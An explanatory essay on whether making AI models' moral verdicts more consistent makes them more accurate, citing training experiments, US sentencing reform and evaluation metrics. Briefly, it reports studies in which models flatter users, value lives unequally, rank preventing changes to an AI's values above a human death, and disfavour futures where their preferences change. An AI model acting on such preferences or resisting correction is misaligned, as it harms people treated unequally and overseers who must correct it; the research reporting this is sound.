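1. A larger model collected dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both.
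2. The small model argued each dilemma from five moral theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and wrote eight answers for each.
3. The same model compared every pair of its eight answers in both orders and picked the better argument. If its choice depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie.
4. The training made the winning kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for length.

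The model received no instructions about which duty should take priority and no reward for giving the same verdict twice. It judged arguments reasonably well to begin with. On arguments that people had written and rated, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time, excluding pairs on which it reached no clear decision.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then gave the model four tests it had not trained on. They also tried putting four worked examples in the original model's prompt, which requires no further training. Some examples were chosen to show the desired behaviour, and others were random. All figures in the table are percentages.

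| | Original model | After training | Four chosen examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Model sides with the narrator whoever tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 | 48.8 |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 | 81.4 |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | no comparable figure | no comparable figure |

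The training more than halved how often the model changed its verdicts. Its answers also sounded more certain. They used "must" and "should" more often, and the share of advice that was vague or indirect fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Someone who checked only whether the model kept to its verdicts would have concluded that it had become a better moral judge.

The other tests give no sign that it was. The second row covers cases in which the model is told about a quarrel by each person in turn and tells both that they did nothing wrong. If either person did something wrong, at least one of those answers is mistaken. This test also measures consistency, and training hardly changed the result. The trained model even became less consistent at comparing arguments. Its preference between two human-written arguments depended on their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%.

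A model accepts the user's framing when it takes for granted assumptions that it should have questioned. The model scored its own replies for this fault, and a larger version of Gemma scored the same replies. Both sets of scores show the fault becoming more common after training, but the larger version marked it much more often, in 54.3% of replies before training and 58.6% afterwards.

The model had to choose the right moral for each fable from five options. Its accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points, with an error range of 1.5 to 4.8 points.

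### Worked examples did better and worse

On the first two rows of the table, four chosen examples in the prompt did better than full training, cutting flips to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%. But each test used a different set of examples, so no single prompt achieved both results.

The examples that made the model less likely to side with the narrator also raised the share of replies that accepted the user's framing from 5.2% to 29%. A model can judge that a narrator behaved badly and still accept their account of what the quarrel was about. Random examples raised the share to 81.4%, so the choice of examples mattered greatly.

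Examples also led the model to call more easy dilemmas impossible to resolve. Of 587 dilemmas with a generally agreed answer, the original model called five impossible. It called 32 impossible with the chosen examples and 103 with random ones. A model that called every dilemma impossible would be perfectly consistent, but it wouldn't help people who need a decision.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a firm verdict learns to reason from the most readily available premises, usually those in the user's question. This would explain why the model became both firmer and easier to mislead. They haven't tested the idea by tracking the two changes during training.

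### How far the experiment can take us

The experiment tested one small model, and larger ones may respond differently. Each version of the training ran only once. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also trained two variants, one on artificial dilemmas and one in which the reward also shaped the model's private reasoning. In both, flips fell about as much as in the main version, the model sided with the narrator somewhat more often, and accuracy on fables stayed below that of the original model. This makes it less likely that the main result was due to chance.

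The training rewarded good arguments, so the gain in consistency was a side effect. The experiment shows that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, but it doesn't show that greater consistency caused the lower score on fables. The training also changed much else about the model, including its style and the length of its answers, and any of these changes could have lowered the score.

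The answers scored as correct are also open to dispute. A fable may support more than one moral, and choosing the moral of a story is a different skill from deciding whether somebody acted wrongly. The framing test penalizes accepting the user's view of a problem, although the user is sometimes right.

Another difficulty is that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured flips and accuracy on different questions. They measured flips on ambiguous dilemmas, which have no agreed answers. Suppose each dilemma nonetheless has one right answer, so that a pair of verdicts that flips contains one right and one wrong. If the only change was that 7.7% of the pairs stopped flipping, accuracy on these dilemmas would have risen or fallen by at most about 4 percentage points. Without agreed answers, we can't tell whether it rose or fell.

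### Other ways to steady a verdict

Most other methods directly try to keep a model's judgment the same when a case is presented differently. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote about 24,000 moral, medical, legal and family dilemmas to stress a different value, describe the consequences as immediate or distant, or use more vivid language, while trying to keep the facts the same. They then compared ways of stopping three small models from changing their decisions in response.

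| Model | Decisions that changed, untreated | Told to be objective | With VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

Telling the models to be objective made them much less stable, and so did asking them to reason step by step. With the objectivity instruction, the rates at which they changed their decisions were all close to 50%, the rate expected from choosing randomly between two options. The instruction may therefore have made their answers more random rather than more responsive to framing.

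VALIGN, which Hwang and colleagues designed, works partly inside the model. It begins with an instruction to step back from urgency and vividness and rely on core values. It then adjusts the list of numbers, h, that represents the case at one stage of the model's processing:

h* = h + αw
h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ)vᵢ

The first line moves h towards w, a direction taken from the model's description of its own values, and α sets how far. The second line removes the part of the result that lies along v₁ to v₄, the four directions in which changes in timing and vividness had moved h the most. Such changes should then have less influence on the decision.

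VALIGN cut the number of changed decisions in all three models, but that number compares a model's decisions with its own earlier ones, not with correct ones. Timing may also matter morally. Its largest effect on Llama was in medical triage, where it changed 78.8% of decisions about which patient to treat first. Hwang and colleagues meant the new wording to leave the facts unchanged, but a doctor who reads that one patient will benefit right now and another months from now may reasonably infer something about how urgent each case is. A model that no longer responds to such wording could miss a real emergency.

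Consistency training changes the model itself. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer to a plain question and trained the model to answer the same way when the question also contained an irrelevant cue, such as the user's own opinion. In a second version, they trained the model to keep its internal activity, rather than its answers, the same across the two questions. Both versions made the model less likely to adopt the user's beliefs.

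The method would have a predictable effect on moral verdicts, although it was not tested on them. It trains the model toward its own answer to the plain question, so that answer becomes harder to dislodge whether it is good or bad. A model that wrongly approves of reading a sister's diary would learn to approve of it no matter what the user thinks. Where a user's objection used to lead the model to the right answer, it would now give the wrong one.

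Kierans and colleagues argue for training models to be self-consistent, and they describe sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, as a failure of invariance. But they also cite a 2026 experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built to study such faults. This could happen if the model already flatters the user when it answers the plain question, because the training would then reinforce the flattery.

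A model also needs sensitivity to context, because a user's message may contain a good argument as well as an opinion. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) concludes that the training makes models follow cues less but doesn't teach them which cues deserve attention. Sauter and Schirmer found that they could raise or lower a model's sensitivity to context by adjusting its internal activity, though someone still has to decide which kinds of context should count. They suggest that a legal assistant might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more.

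### Keeping to one moral theory

A model can also be inconsistent within a single answer, by appealing to duty in one sentence and to consequences in the next. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) found that GPT-5 and two other models relied mainly on one moral theory from start to finish in only about one answer in six. These answers were slightly more accurate than those that switched theories at every step (63.8% versus 61.8%). This might suggest that models should stick to one theory.

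In one test, requiring AI models to use a single moral theory made them less accurate, but only when the prompt set out four steps of reasoning. Six OpenAI models judged 100 moral scenarios with reference answers, either reasoning freely or using a single theory. With the four steps, accuracy was 60.8% when the models could mix theories and 53.4% when they couldn't. Without the steps, it was about 54% in both cases.

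The experiment is more informative than the earlier comparison, because models may keep to one theory mainly when a case is easy. But it doesn't show that keeping to a theory is harmful in itself. Huang and colleagues assigned each of five theories in turn and averaged the results, so a model often had to use a theory that suited the case badly. One of the five bases morality on bargains between self-interested people, and a model that applied it faithfully would disagree with most people about how to treat anyone with nothing to offer. Such a model could be perfectly consistent and still score low because of the theory.

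None of these methods has clearly made a model's moral verdicts more accurate by making them more consistent. The best evidence that this is possible still comes from Wen and colleagues, whose model trained on coherent labels was slightly better at picking the more helpful and harmless reply than one trained on individual people's judgments. But a majority vote determined which reply counted as correct, and a model trained on a lot of human writing is well placed to predict how most people will vote.

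## How consistency can spread one error

To make a judge consistent, someone has to choose which of its conflicting verdicts to keep. That choice may correct a few wrong verdicts, or it may spread their error to every case the judge had right.

Suppose a judge considers ten pairs of strangers in danger. In every pair, one stranger is nearby and the other is on another continent, and helping either would require the same sacrifice and do the same good. In eight pairs, the judge says we owe both strangers equal help. In the other two, the judge can easily picture the nearby stranger and says we owe that stranger more. Assume distance doesn't matter morally, so the eight equal verdicts are right and the other two are wrong.

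The judge can restore consistency by dropping the two verdicts, or by adopting the principle that distance matters and revising the eight.

| | Before | After dropping the two | After adopting the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We owe both equal help" | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| "We owe the nearby stranger more" | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Correct verdicts | 8 | 10 | 0 |

Either repair would give the judge a perfect score on a consistency test. The mistake also spreads beyond these ten pairs, because a judge who has adopted the principle will apply it to every new case.

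### Which verdicts to revise

An obvious rule is to change as few verdicts as possible. Here that means changing two instead of eight, which is better because most of the verdicts were right. If only two had been right, the same rule would have changed the two correct verdicts.

Even when the rule helps on average, it makes large failures more likely. Suppose each of the ten verdicts has an independent 60% chance of being right, and the judge makes all ten match the majority, tossing a coin if there is a tie. The average number of correct verdicts rises from 6 to 7.3. But the judge then gets either all ten right or all ten wrong, and the chance of getting all ten wrong rises from about 1 in 10,000 to 27%. If each verdict has only a 40% chance of being right, the average falls from 4 to 2.7.

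The majority among a person's verdicts also depends on which verdicts they happen to have formed. Huckleberry Finn, for example, would have made the fewest revisions by handing Jim over.

Another rule is to trust the most confident verdicts. Suppose the judge is 90% confident in each of the two verdicts that favour the nearby stranger and 60% confident in each of the other eight. If these figures are accurate and the verdicts are independent, the eight verdicts multiply the odds that distance is irrelevant by 1.5⁸, or about 26, and the two verdicts divide those odds by 9², or 81. If the odds were even to begin with, the chance that distance is irrelevant is now 24%, so the judge should revise the eight verdicts to match the two. In this example, that would make all ten verdicts wrong.

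The mistake was to treat the confidence as accurate. If each of the ten verdicts really had a 60% chance of being right, the eight would have a 92% chance of being correct. Confidence can be trusted when it comes from something that makes judgments more reliable, such as knowing the facts well, but not when it comes from something like how easily the judge can picture the victim.

### Sentencing before and after the guidelines

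In the 1980s, the United States tried to make its federal judges more consistent in sentencing. Until then, a judge could choose almost any sentence within wide legal limits, and higher courts had little power to change it. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, called this freedom "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claims to follow the rule of law.

Frankel helped organise an experiment in which 50 judges proposed sentences based on the same case files. In one case, the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the most lenient chose three years. The disagreement extended beyond a few unusual judges, although some of it arose because the judges made different assumptions about when the prisoner would get parole.

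Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. Liberals wanted equal treatment, and conservatives also wanted to stop judges from being too lenient. The resulting guidelines took effect in November 1987. They use a grid of 258 boxes, with the seriousness of the crime on one side and the offender's criminal record on the other. Each box gives a range of sentences whose top is at most 25% above the bottom. Judges could sentence outside the range only in limited circumstances.

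Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, tested whether the reform made judges' sentences more alike. Many courts assign cases at random, so judges in the same office should receive similar cases over time, and a large difference between their average sentences is probably due to the judges. Using 77,201 cases from 26 offices, they estimated that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 and about 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93.

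The guidelines may be only part of the reason sentences became more consistent. Anderson and colleagues suspect that minimum sentences for drug crimes, which Congress introduced in 1986, contributed substantially. They also measured the sentences judges announced, not the time people served, which parole boards may already have made more equal.

Some of the inconsistency probably moved from judges to prosecutors. Under the guidelines, prosecutors' choices had more influence on the final sentence, and prosecutors also differed. For example, judges needed a request from the prosecutor to reduce a defendant's sentence for helping the prosecution. In 1994, they made this reduction in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania.

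The study did not measure whether sentences became more just. The average sentence rose from 29 months in 1986–87 to 35 months in 1988–93, and critics could argue that judges' sentencing became more alike mainly because lenient sentences disappeared. That would be an improvement only if the lenient sentences had been mistakes.

The commission that wrote the guidelines had reported a more favorable result in 1991, finding less unwarranted disparity after the reform. But it had grouped cases by the factors that the guidelines treated as relevant, so, as Anderson and colleagues point out, the result confirmed only that judges were following the guidelines more closely. A study that uses a rule's own definition of which cases are alike can't show that the rule is wrong.

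### The 100-to-1 ratio

Federal cocaine law shows how a uniform rule can spread one disputed judgment. In 1986, Congress set a 100-to-1 ratio between the amounts of powder and crack cocaine that carried the same minimum sentence (Yeh, 2010, *Federal Cocaine Sentencing Disparity*). Fifty grams of crack therefore counted the same as five kilograms of powder. With few exceptions, judges had to apply the minimums even if they disagreed with them.

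If every judge had followed this ratio perfectly, Anderson and colleagues would have found no disparity between judges. They say the difference between crack and powder sentences isn't disparity by their definition, since it doesn't depend on who the judge is. Whether that difference is justified depends on whether the type of cocaine should affect the punishment.

The American Civil Liberties Union's *Fair Sentencing Act* calls the ratio scientifically unjustifiable because crack and powder are two forms of the same drug. It adds that most people arrested for crack offences were African American, so the ratio led to large racial differences in sentences for comparable crimes.

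Some members of Congress defended punishing crack offences more severely than powder offences. They considered crack at least somewhat more powerful, more addictive and more closely tied to violent crime, according to a 2011 article by Kyle Graham quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Reducing the Crack/Powder Cocaine Disparity*. But they didn't defend a ratio as high as 100 to 1. By 2010, then, even these legislators thought the law had been punishing crack offences too severely relative to powder.

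*Impact of the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010* (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2015) reports that Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in August 2010, and that federal courts sentenced about half as many crack offenders in 2014 as in 2010. That drop doesn't show how much shorter each sentence became, but it suggests that a single change in the law can affect many cases.

The new ratio was a compromise that not everyone thought was right. In *United States v. Williams* (2011), a federal judge who had previously decided that crack and powder should count equally considered whether to adopt the new 18-to-1 ratio when calculating the guideline sentence. He could do so because the guidelines had become advisory after almost two decades of being mandatory, as Yang (2014) explains in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* This freedom lets judges disagree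 with one another again, but it also lets some of them avoid a mistake in the guidelines, within the limits of the minimum sentences set by Congress.

### Why one model's errors don't cancel

A widely used AI model could have a similar effect without any law requiring people to follow it. Suppose 1,000 charities with equal budgets each ask a judge what share of their money to spend abroad. The judges typically miss the right share by 10 percentage points, and are as likely to be too high as too low. If the charities ask different judges, many of the errors cancel, and the total spent abroad is close to the right amount.

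If s is the typical error of one judge, n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between any two judges' errors, the typical error of their average is:

s × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

| Who advises the 1,000 charities | Correlation between errors | Typical error in the overall share |
|---|---|---|
| Different judges with independent errors | 0 | 0.3 points |
| Different judges with partly shared errors | 0.3 | 5.5 points |
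| One model that always gives the same advice | 1 | 10 points |

The middle row is the most realistic for people, who share a culture and often the same education, and for a mix of AI models from different companies, which make some of the same mistakes.

Errors cancel out in the total amount of money sent abroad, but not for individual people. A prisoner who receives 20 years isn't helped by someone else receiving three. If many judges each get 10% of their cases wrong, a single model that also gets 10% of those cases wrong produces the same number of mistaken verdicts.

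Different judges can correct each other if people ask for a second or third opinion. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority verdict is right 97% of the time. If a model is also right 90% of the time but always gives the same answer, asking it three times leaves the figure at 90%. The model also repeats its mistakes on the same kinds of people, so a patient whose needs it underestimates will face the same problem at every hospital that relies on it.

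### Coherent preferences and unequal lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether AI models have coherent preferences. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. Then they looked for a set of values that would explain the choices:

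P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average value a model places on an outcome, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average value, the model should choose each outcome half the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, and the rate fell below 1% for the largest. Their values were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because the models learned from overlapping text.

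Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, seemed to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also seemed to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers could see these unequal weights only by analysing many choices together. They note that the model may deny preferring one country's people if you ask it directly.

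The researchers did not ask GPT-4o for these ratios. They estimated how the value of saving lives rose with the number saved, using a curve of the form:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If the curves for two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between lives is e raised to the power of (difference in b) / a. A difference of 1.15 gives a ratio of about 3 to 1 when a is 1, but 10 to 1 when a is 0.5. A small preference between countries can therefore produce a large ratio if the number of lives has little effect on the model's preferences. A large ratio doesn't by itself show a strong preference for one nationality, though it would be just as alarming in a model that really made such trades.

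The study shows that a model can score high for coherence and still treat people unequally, but it doesn't show that coherence caused the unequal weights.

### What critics and later studies found

Some critics think the test produced part of the result, because the model had to choose one of two options. When researchers let GPT-4o choose a neutral option, it consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue more generally, in *Randomness, Not Representation*, that researchers who survey models' cultural values often fail to check whether they are measuring a property of the model or an artefact of the test.

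Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noticed that models often picked "A" whichever outcome it stood for, and argued that this expressed indifference. Averaging over both orders turned those answers into a 50–50 preference and made the models' other choices easier to predict. They also found similar values when they changed the language, labels and wording of the questions. But these checks don't show how a model would respond if it could refuse to rank the lives.

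In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead of the wording. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates between outcomes were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

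Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, for two regions when it was a video script, and for none in the other contexts. So a model may have no single exchange rate. Trhlik and colleagues found that context shifted the answers in systematic ways, so the errors need not cancel. Thousands of students who asked for an essay could all get essays shifted in the same direction.

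*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also questions whether one ranking is enough. It tested open-weight models on four sets of choices, including the Moral Machine's dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare, and found that several rankings predicted the models' choices better than one.

It's also unclear whether these preferences affect what models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found coherent rankings in seven newer models. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcome only 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. When Zhou and Ackerman instead urged the models to try harder, judges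 preferred that work 76.8% of the time.

This is good evidence that a model's stated preferences needn't be goals that motivate it. It is less reassuring about moral advice, because a model can recommend an outcome without caring about it. Someone who asks which of two groups to save is asking for the kind of choice that Mazeika and colleagues measured.

The link between capability and coherence has held up better than the exact exchange rates. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the ones they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. Models also tended to prefer the same types of question, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings. All 20 tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgments. These preferences were about work, not human lives,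 but they suggest that switching to another company's model may not bring a very different point of view.

### Is a uniform error easier to correct?

The best argument for a uniform judge is that people can find its mistakes, prove them and correct them all at once. Anderson and colleagues needed more than 77,000 cases to measure the differences between judges, and they still couldn't say which judges were too harsh. By contrast, anyone could read the 100-to-1 ratio in the law. A judge who treats one defendant unfairly can point to some detail that made the case different, but that excuse is much harder to make under a fixed rule.

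AI models are even easier to test than judges. A researcher can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing only the victim's nationality, and the model won't get tired or remember its earlier answers. If the verdict changes with nationality every time, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident. The company can then correct the model once, and every user of the new version gets the correction. Correcting 1,000 biased human judges would mean finding and persuading each one.

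Mazeika and colleagues tried such a correction on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They trained it to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training also reduced its political bias on questions outside the training set.

A uniform rule could therefore be better in the long run even if it started out worse. Suppose judges without a shared rule get 5% of cases wrong indefinitely, while a single rule gets 20% wrong until somebody corrects it and none wrong afterwards. Over 40 years, the rule causes fewer errors if the correction comes within ten years. The 100-to-1 ratio lasted 24 years, and those who think crack and powder should count equally would say Congress only partly corrected it. Correcting a rule also doesn't give people back the years they have spent in prison under it.

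A mistake is corrected quickly only if somebody suspects it. When 50 judges proposed sentences from three to 20 years for the same case, at least some of them had to be wrong if there was one right answer. If all 50 had proposed 20 years, there would have been no disagreement to suggest a mistake. People may therefore have less reason to look for a uniform error, although it is easier to prove once someone looks.

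They also need a standard that doesn't come from the judge they are checking. Critics of the 100-to-1 ratio could appeal to scientific evidence and to a belief in racial equality that didn't depend on the sentencing law. If people learn their moral views mainly from one AI model, they will be less likely to notice when it is wrong. The judge who revised the eight correct verdicts about distance has the same problem because none of the judge's remaining verdicts conflicts with the mistaken principle.

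Testers must then test the situations where the error appears. Someone who tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 only with neutral questions would have missed the preferences it showed when writing a school essay. Even after people find a harmful rule, it can remain in force if those it harms have little influence over those who can change it.

The correction has to be right, because it will spread as widely as the original error. Mazeika and colleagues trained their model on votes from another AI model, which played six citizens for each question, so the trained model could have learned the other model's mistakes. They also found that larger models placed less value on futures in which their own strongest preferences had changed. This didn't show that the models would resist retraining, but a future model that did resist would be much harder to correct.

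## What a gain in consistency shows, and what else must be tested

A company can measure how often its model contradicts itself without knowing any right answers. Suppose it reports that the share of moral cases on which the model contradicts itself when someone reverses the question has fallen from 20% to 4%. Simple arithmetic shows how much a buyer can infer from this about the model's accuracy.

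### What fewer flips imply

Suppose the model answers each case in two forms, and each case has one right answer. Let f be the flip rate, the share of cases on which the two answers conflict, and let q be the share of the other cases on which the model is right. As in the roommate example, each conflicting pair is half right, so:

accuracy = f / 2 + (1 − f) × q

You can't work out q from the flip rate. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, accuracy lies between f/2 and 1 − f/2. When the model flipped on 20% of cases, its accuracy was between 10% and 90%. Now that it flips on 4%, its accuracy is between 2% and 98%. Every flip guarantees one right answer and one wrong one, so the drop in flips has raised the highest possible accuracy by eight points and lowered the lowest possible accuracy by the same amount.

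If the model's verdicts on the other cases stayed the same, any change in accuracy comes from the 16% of cases that stopped flipping. Let r be the share of these that settled on the right answer. Accuracy has then changed by 0.16 × (r − 0.5), which is between a loss of eight points and a gain of eight. If three quarters of them had settled correctly, for example, accuracy would have risen by four points. Testers could save effort by asking experts to review only these cases.

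Some dilemmas may have no single right answer, so a flip on one of them is not necessarily a mistake. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (2014) studies this problem in courts, where the law sometimes leaves a case open. The table applies the idea to the model, counting either answer as acceptable when a case is open.

| Share of cases with no single right answer | Acceptable answers if 20% of cases flip | Acceptable answers if 4% of cases flip |
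|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10–90% | 2–98% |
| 10% | 15–95% | 10–100% |
| 20% | 20–100% | 20–100% |

In the last row, all the old flips could have been on open cases, so the model could have become more consistent without correcting any mistakes.

People who defend an inconsistent judge by saying that hard cases have no right answer should also say how many such cases there are. Fischman imagines seven judges who receive cases at random and rule for one side 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of the time. By his formulas, if every case has one right answer, at least 13% of their decisions are wrong. If none of their decisions is wrong, at least half of the cases must have no single right answer.

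Fischman also describes a court where two judges decide every case wrongly and in the same way. A third judge, who decides every case correctly, then joins. The chance that two randomly chosen judges disagree rises from zero to two in three, while the share of wrong decisions falls from 100% to 67%. Anyone who monitored only disagreement would think the court had got worse.

### A judge who condemns everything

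A judge who calls every act wrong is perfectly invariant, because wording, order and repetition never change the verdict. If 90 of the 100 acts in a test are wrong, this judge also scores 90% for accuracy. But the judge has no sensitivity, because the verdict stays the same even when the morally relevant facts change.

Psychologists who study expertise use a measure that would expose this judge. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index divides how much a judge's ratings differ between cases (discrimination) by how much they differ when the same case is repeated (inconsistency). In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) recommend it for work such as sentencing and grading, where there is no agreed list of right answers. In the table, three invented judges each rate three acts twice, from 0 (fine) to 10 (terrible).

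| Act | Gita | Hugo | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a close friend about liking a present | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 5, 6 |
| Breaking a promise to help a colleague move house | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 6, 5 |
| Stealing a stranger's life savings | 7, 9 | 1, 3 | 5, 6 |
| Index | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Gita's average ratings for the three acts are 2, 5 and 8, and her overall average is 5. The squared distances of the three averages from the overall average add up to 18. Multiplying by 2, because there are two ratings per act, and dividing by 2, which is one less than the number of acts, gives a discrimination of 18. Each of the six ratings is 1 away from the average for its act, so the squared distances add up to 6. Dividing by 3 (six ratings minus three acts) gives an inconsistency of 2. The index is discrimination divided by inconsistency, or 18/2 = 9.

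Ines repeats her ratings more closely than Gita does, but Ines's average rating is the same for all three acts, so her index is 0. The judge who gives every act the same rating every time has no index, because the numerator and denominator are both zero.

Hugo scores as well as Gita, although he thinks a white lie is worse than ruining a stranger. He reliably judges acts by how close the victim is to the wrongdoer. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can get a misleadingly high score on the index. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars and human behaviour but whose predictions have nothing to do with reality.

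Weiss and colleagues compared the index with accuracy in two tasks that have right answers. They ranked 20 students at mental arithmetic and 12 experienced golfers at putting, first by accuracy and then by the index. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. That is impressive for a measure that doesn't use the right answers or the position of the target. But everyone doing a given task had the same goal, and the index for golf used only the distance the ball travelled, so a golfer who hit every ball the right distance in the wrong direction would have scored just as well.

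### Changing one thing that matters

A tester could catch Hugo by giving him two cases that differ in one morally relevant feature, such as how much the victim loses, and checking whether his verdict changes in the right direction. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses 73 pairs of this kind, one of which compares lying to save innocent lives with lying to save your public face. If exactly one act in each pair is wrong, Hugo, who condemns everything, gets half of the verdicts right but never both in a pair. Someone who tosses a coin for each case gets both right in about a quarter of the pairs.

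The result is meaningful only if the tester is right that the feature matters and nothing else that could affect the verdict changes. The second condition is hard to meet. "Innocent lives" sounds better than "public face", so a model could get this pair right by reacting to the words. Testers can guard against this by including pairs in which the unpleasant words describe the better act. For example, lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding is better than lying to a loving mother about where her child is.

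A tester should also change details that don't matter. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May discusses how the morality of deceit depends on context. Lying to your spouse is usually acceptable if you are planning a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. A judge whose verdict depends on the party but not on the day has shown both sensitivity and invariance.

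A judge has to notice a relevant feature before weighing it. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests this with 1,000 cases and finds that eight models picked out substantially the same features in clean and altered versions of a case. This is evidence of stability, but a model that overlooked the same feature in both versions would also pass.

### Cases on which almost everyone agrees

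Testers can also ask about cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether you may poison a neighbour's well as a joke. These cases are more useful for identifying unsound judges than for confirming sound ones. Suppose 99% of sound judges and 80% of unsound ones would pass such a test, and you initially think a judge is equally likely to be either. Failing the test lowers the chance that the judge is sound from 50% to about 5%, while passing raises it only to about 55%.

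Easy cases are still worth including, because an attempt to make a model more consistent can worsen its judgment of them. The worked examples that made De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' model flip less often also led it to label more easy cases impossible to resolve, which counting flips would not have revealed.

Testing a judge on easy cases assumes that nearly everyone is right about them. In the Missouri of Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*, the list of easy cases could have included returning a runaway slave to his owner, and Huck would have failed the test by protecting Jim.

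### Pressure in both directions

A good judge accepts correction and resists attempts to mislead it. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models for both. Before each question, they inserted a note claiming that experts or other respondents had chosen one of the two answers, without arguing for it. They counted how often a note for the right answer corrected a mistake, and how often a note for the wrong answer overturned a correct verdict. The table gives the results for the most forceful notes.

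| | Mistakes corrected | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral questions | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Moral questions, after an instruction to judge independently | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| Moral questions, with a sentence or two of reasoning first | 51.0% | 50.7% |

On factual questions, the models followed good notes more often than bad ones. On moral questions, they followed both about equally, which Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness. Telling the models to judge independently more than halved the number of right answers that the notes overturned, but it also prevented more than half of the corrections. A test that used only misleading notes would have shown a clear improvement and missed the lost corrections.

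The moral result is weaker than it looks, because the models agreed with the moral answer key only 50.3% of the time before they saw any notes. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, the notes' "helpful" and "misleading" labels are effectively random, and the two rates should be about equal however well the model handles pressure.

Kim and Flanigan tried to rule out ambiguous questions by looking only at those on which at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer, and the pattern remained. But by their own counts, the models' answers matched the key only 51% of the time even on these questions. Either the models make many of the same moral mistakes, or something went wrong with the key or with turning the original questions into a choice between two options. The models are also old; the best known is GPT-4o.

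The design is worth trying again with a better answer key. Challenging the models with good and bad arguments would also be fairer, since a bare claim about what experts think gives a judge little to evaluate.

### Judges who start from different places

Without an answer key, testers can check whether different judges reach the same verdict. Two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of cases, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A tester who observes 82% agreement could therefore estimate that each judge is 90% accurate. But two independent judges who are each right only 10% of the time would also agree on 82% of cases, so the tester has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

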